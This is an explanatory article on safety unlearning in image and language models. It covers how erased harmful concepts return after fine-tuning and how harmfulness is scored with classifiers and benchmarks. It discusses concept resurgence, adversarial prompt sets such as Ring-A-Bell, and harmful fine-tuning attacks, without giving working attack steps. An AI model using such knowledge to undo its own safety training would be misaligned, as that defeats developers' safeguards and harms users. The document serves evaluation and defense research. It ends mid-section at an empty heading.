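# How much safety survives when an unlearned model is fine-tuned, and how the remaining harmfulness is measured

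## Unlearning, fine-tuning and the harmful loss

Safety unlearning changes a model's weights so that the model no longer produces some class of harmful output. Researchers also call it concept erasure in text-to-image models, where the class is usually a concept such as nudity or violence. It exists because the other remedies are weak or compute-intensive. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that users with the source code can easily bypass an output filter, and that retraining Stable Diffusion, the openly released image model behind much of this research, on cleaned data takes more than 150,000 GPU hours. Cleaning the data also doesn't work reliably, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on cleaned data and still produces explicit images.

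A developer may release an unlearned model as a safe starting point, and users may then fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data, to add a face or an artistic style. A model can score as safe after unlearning, meaning that few of its images for a fixed set of risky prompts are harmful, but further training can still lower its harmful loss, the error it makes in predicting harmful examples. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied how well unlearning survives developers' ordinary updates, and called the return of an erased concept "concept resurgence". In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) were especially concerned that users with no bad intent and no harmful data might undo the unlearning without noticing.

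### How an image model learns, and how people retrain it

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, developers take an image $x$ with its caption $p$, pick a timestep $t$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two into a noisy image $\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule and set how much picture and how much noise go into the mix. The network $\hat\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image, the caption and the timestep, and has to predict the noise. Its training loss, in the notation of Li and colleagues, is

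$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t,\,(x,p)\sim D}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\; p,\; t) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

The loss is the squared distance between the predicted noise and the real noise, averaged over images, noise draws and timesteps, with a factor $w_t$ that balances the noise levels. A network with a low loss on pictures of dogs captioned "a dog" can turn pure noise into a picture of a dog when given that caption as a prompt. Likewise, a network with a low loss on harmful pictures and their captions can generate harmful pictures.

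Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors, which enter the network through its cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains that two matrices in these layers, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each text vector into a "key" and a "value". The keys determine which regions of the image a word affects, and the values determine what the word contributes there. Several unlearning methods change these two matrices and little else.

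*EraseAnything++* (2026) concerns the newest image models, which combine transformers with flow matching. In this training scheme, the network predicts a velocity (the direction in which the noisy image should move) instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an older unlearning loss adapted to velocity predictions, so the ideas below still apply if the error in predicted noise is replaced with the error in predicted velocity. It is less clear whether the measurements apply to these models, since the two fine-tuning studies named above used the Stable Diffusion family.

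Fine-tuning uses the same denoising loss as the original training but different data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. By default, Li and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps, with one image per step and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is light compared with the original training.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ the adapted matrix is

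$$\hat W = W + B D, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{in}} \times r},\quad D \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{out}}},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension. A 768 by 320 matrix has 245,760 entries; at rank 4 LoRA trains 4,352 numbers in its place, under 2 per cent. It is tempting to think that LoRA must therefore be gentler on unlearning, because the unlearned weights are still there untouched. But the model computes with the sum $W + BD$, and a small addition can cancel a small edit.

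Personalisation fine-tunes a model for a few steps on a handful of reference images so that it can draw one particular dog or face. Users can do it with LoRA or with dedicated methods such as DreamBooth, which can add a loss term to preserve the model's existing ability to draw ordinary images. Neither the standard denoising loss nor its personalised version includes a term for harmful output, so any change in the harmful loss during harmless fine-tuning is a side effect.

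### Taking a concept out

Li and colleagues write the general aim of safety unlearning as a sum of two terms. With the symbol $U$ for the first of them, it reads

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; U(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta)$$

Minimizing the term $U$ reduces harmful output, and a lower value means the model has unlearned more thoroughly. The term $R$ preserves usefulness. It is often the squared difference between the noise predictions of the current model and the original model on a set of harmless prompts. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to $U$. If $\alpha$ is very small, the loss may be lowest for a model that draws nothing well.

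The two terms can conflict during training. Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* when erasing aeroplanes from a small diffusion model. With a plain weighted sum of the two terms, updates that agreed with the preservation gradient tended to oppose the erasure gradient, and vice versa. Their method, EraseDiff, trains the model to respond to a harmful prompt with the noise prediction for a different concept. It treats erasure as a constraint on the preservation problem, which kept the updates mostly in agreement with both gradients.

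ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the oldest of the methods that matter here. *CRCE* (2025) describes it as self-distillation: a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, supplies the targets for the copy in training. For a noisy image $x_t$ and a concept $c$ to erase, the target is

$$\hat\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\hat\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, c, t) - \hat\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, t)\right]$$

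The bracketed term is the change in the prediction caused by the concept. ESD subtracts this term, scaled by $\eta$, so the new model learns to steer away from the concept when the prompt contains it. ESD needs no training images. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), the ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers and suits artistic styles, while ESD-u trains the remaining layers and suits broad concepts such as nudity.

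Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, solves directly for new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ instead of training with gradients. The new matrices map the text vector of the unwanted concept to the output of a harmless one, and a second set of terms in the objective preserves the outputs for other concepts. For example, UCE maps an artist's name to "art" and "nudity" to the empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

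MACE, a hybrid method by Lu and colleagues, first edits the same two matrices so that the words around the unwanted phrase no longer carry traces of it. It then trains a separate LoRA for each concept to suppress the attention that the phrase itself attracts, and merges these LoRAs into one model. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to find the weights with the most influence on the unwanted content and concentrates the unlearning on those.

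SafeGen targets sexual imagery by changing the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another without using the text, so its effect should not depend on the wording of the prompt. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resists such prompts best when it erases concepts in the text encoder and penalizes drift on the concepts that should be kept.

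### Harmful loss and its sign

Take a set $D_{\text{harm}}$ of harmful images with their captions. The harmful loss of an image model is its ordinary denoising loss on that set:

$$L_H(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta, D_{\text{harm}})$$

A low harmful loss means that the model predicts harmful pictures well, which it must do to draw them. Unlearning is meant to raise this loss. Some methods do so directly, by training the model to predict harmful examples incorrectly. Li and colleagues note that this can produce distorted, mosaic-like images for harmful prompts and for related ones. ESD and UCE raise the loss indirectly, by steering harmful prompts towards something else. A model trained to do this will usually also predict harmful pictures badly.

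For language models the examples are harmful questions $x$ with harmful answers $y$, and the error is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$L_H(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

A model that assigns a probability of one half to every token of a harmful answer has a harmful loss of about 0.69. If the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the harmful training loss, measured on harmful examples used in the fine-tuning, from the harmful testing loss, measured on harmful examples the model was never trained on. When the fine-tuning data is harmless, only the harmful testing loss exists.

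There is a trap in the literature here. Li and colleagues, whose method ResAlign tries to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning, give the name "harmful loss" to the negative of the denoising error:

$$L_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{ResAlign}}(\theta) = -L_H(\theta)$$

ResAlign defines the harmful loss as the negative of the denoising error on harmful pictures, which is sensible because minimising it makes the error grow. But this reverses what a rise or fall in the loss means. Suppose a model's denoising error on harmful pictures is 0.40 after unlearning and falls to 0.25 after fine-tuning, a partial relapse. In the ResAlign notation, the harmful loss has risen from −0.40 to −0.25, and the method penalises that rise. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, and in everyday usage, the loss has fallen. From here on, "harmful loss" always means the positive error $L_H$, so unlearning raises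 it and a relapse lowers it.

Harmful loss also differs from the harmfulness score, which is the share of finished outputs that a classifier or judge marks as harmful. The loss is computed on existing images and averaged over all noise levels. The two should roughly move in opposite directions, but no fixed formula converts one into the other.

### Three properties that one score can blur

The harmfulness score measures only what a model currently outputs for the test prompts, so it can miss what the model could output if prompted differently. Lu and colleagues make part of this an explicit requirement called "generality", which means that erasing a concept should also block its synonyms. To show why that is hard, they replaced the text vector of the word "puppy" in ordinary Stable Diffusion with that of the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy because the end marker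 had absorbed the meaning of the words before it. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) shows that adversarially chosen prompts can also make an ESD-treated model produce inappropriate images again.

The third property is how easily training restores the harmful output. Training changes the weights, so a model that withstands every possible prompt could still fail here. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is the usual objective, which suppresses harmful output at the current weights but has no term for the nearby weights that fine-tuning may reach.

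An invented model with two weights illustrates the difference. One weight, $k$, is how much of a harmful picture the model has stored, and the other, $g$, is a gate between the prompt and that store. The strength of the harmful content in the output is $s = g \times k$, the harmful loss is $(1 - s)^2$, and a judge marks the output as harmful when $s$ is above 0.4. Before unlearning, both weights are 1, so $s = 1$ and the harmful loss is zero. Two developers each unlearn this model. The first only closes the gate ($g = 0$, $k = 1$). The second closes the gate and empties the store ($g = 0$, $k = 0$). Assume that no prompt can open the gate in either version.

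| | Gate $g$ | Store $k$ | Strength $s$ | Harmful loss | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed only, today | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | harmless |
| Gate closed and store emptied, today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | harmless |
| Gate closed only, after harmless fine-tuning | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | harmful |
| Gate closed and store emptied, after harmless fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | harmless |

Before fine-tuning, the two models have the same score, the same response to every prompt and the same harmful loss. A user then fine-tunes each on harmless pictures that happen to need the same gate, which moves the gate to 0.5. Only the first model relapses. The second is still vulnerable because its gate is half open, but its store would begin to refill only if it were trained on harmful pictures.

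The same pattern occurs in real networks, although they have no such simple gate. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. Before fine-tuning, a face-recognition model identified the erased celebrities in 0.1 per cent of images after UCE and in none after EraseDiff, so EraseDiff looked slightly better. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.4 per cent for UCE and 69.3 per cent for EraseDiff. Celebrity faces are not a safety hazard in the way that violent images are, and a name may be easier to erase than a diffuse concept. Even so, the results before fine-tuning gave no warning that EraseDiff would do so much worse afterwards.

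A model could do well on the third property in more than one sense. For language models fine-tuned on data that may include harmful examples, Huang and colleagues distinguish two goals. The first is to make the harmful examples untrainable, so that the harmful training loss stays high however long the fine-tuning runs. The second is for the model to keep refusing harmful questions it has not seen, even if it fits the harmful examples perfectly. Several groups have attempted the first goal, but Huang and colleagues knew of no successful attempt at the second.

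## How harmfulness is scored before and after fine-tuning

To test whether unlearning survives fine-tuning, researchers score the unlearned model, fine-tune it, and score it again in the same way. They use software to classify the images as harmful or harmless because there are so many of them. The best-known list of risky prompts has 4,703 entries, so generating ten images per prompt yields 47,030 images for each version of the model.

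### One measurement, step by step

A researcher has to test every model in the comparison on the same list of risky prompts, and should also use the same random seeds. A seed determines the noise a picture starts from, so when two models are given the same prompt and seed, any difference between their pictures comes from their weights.

The sampler and the guidance scale also need to stay the same before and after fine-tuning. The sampler is the procedure that removes the noise step by step, and the guidance scale sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. A higher guidance scale could raise the score on risky prompts even if the weights hadn't changed. For this reason, *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for how well safety methods survive harmless fine-tuning, holds both settings fixed.

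The model then generates $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A classifier $c$ gives each one a 1 if it counts as harmful and a 0 if it doesn't, and the harmfulness score is the percentage of ones:

$$h(\theta) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i)$$

If the classifier flags 360 of 1,000 images, the score is 36 per cent. After fine-tuning, the researcher repeats the whole process with the new weights. Fine-tuning is also partly random, for example in the order of the training images, so one run may not be typical. Li and colleagues ran their main fine-tuning experiments three times with different seeds and averaged the scores.

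A garbled picture contains nothing harmful, so a model that can no longer produce recognisable images gets a perfect safety score. Studies therefore report image quality alongside harmfulness. In the tests by Alam and colleagues, EraseDiff had one of the better safety scores of eleven methods and the worst image quality. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs then improved the image quality of all eleven. When a damaged model like this one scores as more harmful after fine-tuning, part of the rise may be because it can produce recognisable images again.

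### The I2P prompts

Most scores in this field use I2P (inappropriate image prompts). Schramowski, Brack and colleagues built it for *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) to test a method that steers images away from harmful content during generation without changing the model's weights. They used it to measure how often Stable Diffusion produces images that people might find offensive, threatening or distressing, and divided such images into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

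The prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores images people made with Stable Diffusion, along with the prompts they typed. Schramowski and colleagues searched it for 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying", "eating disorder" and "vandalism", and took the prompts of the top 250 images for each. Some images appeared under several keywords, so they removed the duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts.

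Lexica's search matches the query to the picture, not to the wording of the prompt, so many I2P prompts sound harmless. An automatic text toxicity detector rated only 1.5 per cent of I2P prompts as toxic, and a word filter would also catch few of them. A prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly with how often it led to inappropriate images. I2P is therefore a good test for the harm that matters most here, in which an ordinary user gets a harmful picture without asking for one.

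To estimate how risky each prompt is, Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images from it with Stable Diffusion, ran two classifiers on them, and recorded the percentage that at least one classifier flagged. They labelled a prompt "hard" if at least half of its images were flagged. The dataset also lists the seed, guidance scale and image size for every prompt, so other researchers can reproduce the images.

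I2P is biased towards the model it came from. It consists of prompts that in 2022 led early Stable Diffusion to draw images matching a risky keyword. A newer model with a different text encoder may produce harmful images from different prompts, in which case a low I2P score would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### Average and worst case

Schramowski and colleagues compute two measures from these images. One is the inappropriate probability, the share of all images that the classifiers flag. For Stable Diffusion v1.4 it was 39 per cent overall and ranged by category from 34 per cent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 per cent for shocking images.

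The expected maximum inappropriateness is the highest share of flagged images that any one prompt produces in a random sample of 25 prompts, averaged over many such samples. Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 96 per cent, so someone who tries 25 of these prompts should expect at least one of them to return almost only inappropriate images.

Inappropriate probability and expected maximum can disagree sharply. If one model produces one harmful image in ten for every prompt, and another produces only harmful images for one prompt in ten and no harmful images for the rest, both have an inappropriate probability of 10 per cent. The expected maximum over 25 prompts is 10 per cent for the first model and about 93 per cent for the second, because 25 random prompts will nearly always include at least one that produces harmful images.

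Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second measure. It picks out the most extreme prompt, so a classifier that sometimes flags harmless images will inflate it, and more so as the number of prompts grows. The later fine-tuning studies reasonably use averages for their main scores, but an average can't distinguish a model that regains a little harmfulness on every prompt from one that regains all of it on a few.

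### How the classifiers decide

Q16 covers the widest range of content among the older classifiers. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a text that describes it. Q16 has two vectors trained to act as text prompts, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones. They replace descriptions written by hand and don't correspond to actual words. Q16 flags an image if its CLIP vector is more similar to the first of these vectors than to the second.

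These vectors were trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). An average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate. So a Q16 flag means roughly that an image resembles photographs American raters disapproved of, which is a broader category than dangerous images. The photographs included almost no explicit nudity, and Q16 does poorly on it.

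NudeNet detects parts of the body in an image and returns a label for each one, such as exposed genitalia, with a confidence value. The researcher decides which labels count and how high the confidence must be. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and let otherwise provocative images pass. Counting bare breasts or buttocks as well, or accepting less confident detections, will give a higher score for the same pictures.

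*Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu et al., 2023) introduced the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC). Like Q16, MHSC starts from CLIP's vector for the image. It passes this vector to five small classifiers, or "heads", each of which decides whether the image contains one kind of content: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political.

LLaVA-Guard is a vision-language model that takes as input an image and a written safety policy, which lists categories of content and what is acceptable in each. It answers in text with a rating of safe or unsafe, the category concerned and a short explanation. An evaluator who wants to permit medical nudity, for example, can edit the policy, whereas Q16 would need new training data. Because of doubts about Q16's reliability, Alam and colleagues replaced it with LLaVA-Guard, which they used alongside NudeNet.

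Li and colleagues use two scores, and their names recur throughout the literature on fine-tuning. The inappropriate rate, or IP, is the share of images for I2P prompts that NudeNet flags. The unsafe score, or US, is the share that MHSC flags for a different list of prompts, which Qu and colleagues compiled. In both cases Li and colleagues kept only the sexual prompts, since most of the unlearning methods that they compared target sexual content. The original Stable Diffusion v1.4, before any unlearning, scores as follows:

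| Score | Prompts | Classifier | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate probability (Schramowski and colleagues) | all of I2P | Q16 or NudeNet | 39% |
| Inappropriate probability (Schramowski and colleagues) | I2P, sexual only | Q16 or NudeNet | 35% |
| Inappropriate rate (Li and colleagues) | I2P, sexual only | NudeNet | 36.0% |
| Unsafe score (Li and colleagues) | Unsafe prompts, sexual only | MHSC | 18.5% |

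Stable Diffusion scores 36 per cent on one test of sexual content and half that on another. Each score depends on the test's prompts, its classifier and its rule for what counts as harmful, so neither is the model's "true" harmfulness. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract an unsafe score from an inappropriate rate, or to compare IP values from two papers that set NudeNet up differently. The close match between 35 and 36.0 per cent is partly coincidence, since Q16 contributed to the first figure but not the second.

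The choice of prompts can also change what the score measures. Besides I2P, Alam and colleagues use Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures. If the harmfulness score on those prompts rises after fine-tuning, the model may have become easier to trick, even if ordinary users would notice no difference.

### Scoring answers instead of images

The procedure is the same for language models, with questions in place of prompts and answers in place of pictures. Researchers commonly take the questions from BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers that people have labelled for several kinds of harm. The fine-tuned model answers questions from the BeaverTails test set, and a moderation model trained on the labelled pairs flags the harmful answers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers flagged.

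The moderation model needs both the question and the answer as input, because the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. For example, "Yes, mix them in a closed room" is harmless if the question is about paint but dangerous if it is about certain cleaning products. If the tested model always picks the most probable next token, its answers are not random, so the researcher has no seeds to fix.

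Many BeaverTails questions openly ask for something harmful, so a safe language model can score well by recognising the request and refusing. An unlearned image model usually can't refuse, so its score depends on what it draws. A harmful score of 20 per cent for a language model therefore doesn't describe the same degree of failure as an inappropriate rate of 20 per cent for an image model. Both measures count nonsense output as harmless.

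### From two scores to a measure of change

The simplest measure of change is the harmfulness increase. Write $h_{\text{unl}}$ for the score of the unlearned model and $h_{\text{ft}}$ for its score after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_h = h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{unl}}$$

If a model's harmfulness score rises from 2 to 7 per cent after fine-tuning, the increase is 5 percentage points, or five more harmful images per hundred risky prompts when each prompt yields one image. Alam and colleagues call this difference the safety drift. Some studies also measure how long harmful output takes to return during further training, which requires scoring the model more than twice.

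SPQR converts the drift into a robustness score between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta_h}}$$

A model whose safety is unaffected by fine-tuning gets an $R$ of 0.5, not 1, because $e^0 = 1$. A value above 0.5 means the model became less harmful during fine-tuning, and $R$ is close to 1 only if harmfulness falls a lot.

$R$ also depends heavily on the unit of $\Delta_h$. If the scores are fractions, a rise from 0.02 to 0.07 gives 0.49, close to the 0.5 for no change, and $R$ always falls between 0.27 and 0.73. If they are percentages, the same rise gives 0.007. Alam and colleagues don't state the unit next to the formula, but they define safety as $1 - h/100$, which only makes sense for percentages. They also report robustness values as low as 0.011 and as high as 1.000, which fractions could not produce.

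The formula is extremely steep when harmfulness is expressed as a percentage. Alam and colleagues report a score of 0.149 for an unlearning method called Forget-Me-Not and describe its robustness as collapsing. Taken at face value, that score corresponds to a rise in harmfulness of only 1.7 percentage points. Beyond a rise of about 5 points the score is practically zero, so moderate and total relapses score nearly the same.

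Some of the printed values don't fit the percentage scale either. SalUn has a safety score of 0.998, so its harmfulness before fine-tuning is 0.2 per cent and can fall by at most 0.2 points, which would cap its robustness at 0.55. But Alam and colleagues report a robustness of 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA, and a value of 1.000 would require a fall of more than 7 points. Perhaps the safety and robustness scores come from different prompts, or the calculation includes a rescaling that the formula omits. Either way, converting published robustness values back into percentage points is risky.

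Alam and colleagues checked whether the formula's steepness affects their ranking by dividing $\Delta_h$ by a "temperature" of 0.5, 2 or 5 before applying the formula. At a temperature of 5, a five-point rise gives 0.27 instead of 0.007. The order of the methods on the overall benchmark hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. This supports using the benchmark to rank methods, but not to measure how much safety a particular method lost.

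The overall SPQR score has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of safety, prompt adherence, image quality and robustness, and a harmonic mean drops sharply when any one component is low. A model with perfect safety, prompt adherence and image quality scores 0.8 if its harmfulness doesn't change during fine-tuning, but 0.03 if its harmfulness rises by 5 points.

### Retained safety gain

None of these measures directly answers the question a developer would probably ask first: how much of what unlearning achieved is still there? One line of arithmetic on the published scores gives an answer. With $h_{\text{orig}}$ for the score of the original model, the retained safety gain is

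$$G = \frac{h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{ft}}}{h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}}}$$

$G$ is the percentage of the reduction in harmfulness achieved by unlearning that remains after fine-tuning. It is 100 per cent if fine-tuning leaves the harmfulness score unchanged, zero if the model becomes as harmful as the original, and negative if it becomes more harmful than that. $G$ is not an established metric, and neither Li and colleagues nor Alam and colleagues report it.

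Suppose an original model scores 36 per cent for harmfulness and unlearning lowers its score to 2 per cent. One user's fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score to 7 per cent, and another's raises it to 30 per cent.

| Measure | 2% rises to 7% | 2% rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness increase | 5 points | 28 points |
| Score after divided by score before | 3.5 | 15 |
| SPQR robustness, scores as percentages | 0.007 | practically 0 |
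| SPQR robustness, scores as fractions | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Retained safety gain | 85% | 18% |

The first user still has most of the benefit of unlearning, while the second has lost most of it. The increase in harmfulness and the retained gain both show this difference. The robustness score does not show it on either scale, because both cases look like total failures in percentages and like almost no change in fractions.

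The ratio in the second row, "3.5 times as harmful", is misleading when the starting score is near zero. A model that goes from 0.1 to 2 per cent becomes twenty times as harmful, while one that goes from 10 to 30 per cent becomes only three times as harmful, yet most people would rather use the first. If both originally scored 36 per cent, the first retains 95 per cent of its safety gain and the second retains 23 per cent. Ratios with tiny denominators are also very noisy. In a test with 1,000 images, a starting score of 0.1 per cent is a single flagged image, and one more would halve the ratio.

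The retained gain $G$ can also mislead. If a weak method lowers the score from 36 to 18 per cent and the score stays there after fine-tuning, the method retains 100 per cent of its gain, but almost one image in five is still harmful. If unlearning lowered the score by only a couple of points, small random changes will make $G$ vary widely. $G$ should always be reported alongside the residual harmfulness, which is the score after fine-tuning.

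### Which original model to compare with

The worked example uses the original model, as its developer released it, as the reference. A better reference is the original model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, because the user will fine-tune a model in any case and is choosing whether to start from the unlearned model or the original.

Fine-tuning can also change the score of a model that hasn't been unlearned. A model fine-tuned on cartoon animals, for example, may start to draw them for many kinds of prompts, including risky ones. Suppose that this lowers the original model's score from 36 to 20 per cent, while the unlearned model's score rises from 2 to 7 per cent. The retained gain is 85 per cent when measured against the untouched original, but $(20 - 7)/(20 - 2)$, or 72 per cent, when measured against the fine-tuned original. The first figure includes an improvement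 that came from the cartoon training rather than from unlearning.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence of the size of this effect in practice. They fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 four times, each time with a different personalisation method and set of harmless images. Its inappropriate rate was 36.0 per cent before fine-tuning and between 32.4 and 36.5 per cent afterwards. This small shift hardly matters after a mild relapse but can matter more after a severe one. If the reference in the worked example drops from 36 to 32 per cent, the first user's retained gain falls from 85 to 83 per cent. For the second user, whose model had returned to 30 per cent, it falls from 18 to 7 per cent.

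So the missing comparison matters most where unlearning has nearly failed. Li and colleagues don't report it for their main experiments, in which they fine-tuned the unlearned models on two other sets of harmless images, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The retained gain for those experiments has to be calculated from the untouched original model instead, so a low value could be off by ten points or more.

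## How accurate the scores are

A harmfulness score can be wrong because the classifier mislabels some images, or because the test uses so few images that chance strongly affects the result. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, but mostly on models that had not been fine-tuned after unlearning.

### Checking the classifiers against people

Alam and colleagues compared the two classifiers behind SPQR, NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, with human judgement on 250 images that covered nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood. Three people independently labelled each image safe or unsafe, and the majority label counted as the truth. Averaged over the five categories, the combined classifiers wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe images and missed 11 per cent of the unsafe ones. They did worst on violence, where they wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the safe images and missed 17 per cent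 of the unsafe ones. For nudity, the figures were 12 and 10 per cent.

The study also reports an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful images that the classifiers flag. But precision depends on how many of the tested images are harmful, and the published figures are consistent only if roughly 40 per cent of the 250 were. An unlearned model should produce a much smaller share. Suppose that 2 per cent of its images are harmful and the error rates stay the same. Every 100 images would then produce about 1.8 correct flags and 9.8 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged images would be harmful.

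Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge. It labels each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation, or not relevant, meaning that the image contains nothing of the kind being tested. Twenty people supplied 1,662 labels for 400 images. In the published comparison of 328 images, the model's labels matched the human labels 82.6 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from 93.0 per cent for sexual content to 70.0 per cent for harassment.

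That is encouraging for the many fine-tuning studies that score only sexual prompts. However, the classifiers that Alam and colleagues tested were no better at nudity than at the other categories, so the advantage may be specific to this judge.

Qwen3-VL-8B is also poor at distinguishing degrees of harm. Kil and colleagues asked it to pick the safer image in each of 672 pairs. It declared a tie in more than half of the pairs, though when it did pick, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time. A judge like this could miss a change in a model whose images become somewhat more explicit after fine-tuning but still get the same label.

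### Two classifiers, the same images

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained only the text encoder of an image model, so that prompts about nudity produce nearly the same internal vectors as harmless prompts. They then moved the retrained encoders into FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model, and tested it on three sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safety measures. On one set, Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet still flagged 48.10 per cent of the images.

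Inspecting flagged images showed that NudeNet had been triggered by the upper chests, midriffs and shoulders of clothed people. The same images were therefore scored again with LLaVA-Guard, and only those it rated unsafe for nudity or sexually explicit content were counted.

| Prompts | FLUX.1-dev | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by LLaVA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | original | 67.90% | 11.50% |
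| MMA | after TEA | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | original | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| Ring-A-Bell | after TEA | 48.10% | 16.46% |
| P4D | original | 58.68% | 20.66% |
| P4D | after TEA | 13.22% | 0.83% |

NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard must have disagreed about at least 56 per cent of the original model's images on the MMA prompts. Their disagreement also affects how well unlearning seems to work. On Ring-A-Bell, TEA reduced the number of harmful images by a third according to NudeNet and by almost two thirds according to LLaVA-Guard.

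Nobody labelled the full set of images by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from NudeNet's false alarms and how much from nudity that LLaVA-Guard missed. Farashah and colleagues also added LLaVA-Guard after a disappointing result for their own method, which is a reason for some caution. They suggest that NudeNet flags FLUX images more often because they have higher resolution and more realistic skin. If so, error rates measured on Stable Diffusion v1.4 won't apply to newer models.

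In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They tested their unlearned model with an attack that searches for prompts that bring the erased concept back. Each case pools the images from the ordinary prompt and from the attack. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, while their own protocol found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. The false alarms included male torsos, armour, puppets and patches of blur that resembled censorship.

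In their protocol, LLaVA-Guard answers two questions: whether explicit anatomy is visibly recognisable, and whether the picture as a whole is a nude composition. Both answers must be yes with sufficient confidence. In addition, either the anatomy answer must be very confident or NudeNet must detect one of the relevant body parts with a confidence of at least 0.70.

Xiang and colleagues set these limits using 83 hand-labelled images. The protocol raised no false alarms on them but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images, or 21 per cent. With so few explicit images, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent. The absence of false alarms also somewhat overstates the protocol's accuracy, because the same images were used to choose the limits and to test them. So "none of 118" is good evidence that NudeNet's count of 36 is far too high, but weaker evidence that the true count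 is zero.

They also scored nine other models with both NudeNet and their protocol. On ordinary prompts for nudity, NudeNet flagged the original Stable Diffusion in 94.1 per cent of cases and their protocol flagged it in 35.6 per cent. The figures were 24.6 and 0.0 per cent for a model unlearned with UCE, and 21.2 and 2.5 per cent for one unlearned with ESD. ESD therefore looks slightly safer than UCE under NudeNet and slightly less safe under the protocol, but each difference is only three or four cases, so neither ranking is good evidence of which model is safer.

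Tests on celebrities have the same problem on a smaller scale. A face-recognition model identified eight images from the VisualErase model as Taylor Swift, but Xiang and colleagues judged that none of them looked like her. Errors of that size, between 4 and 8 per cent of the images in each attack, couldn't explain the 69.3 per cent relapse that Suriyakumar and colleagues measured for EraseDiff.

### What counts as harmful

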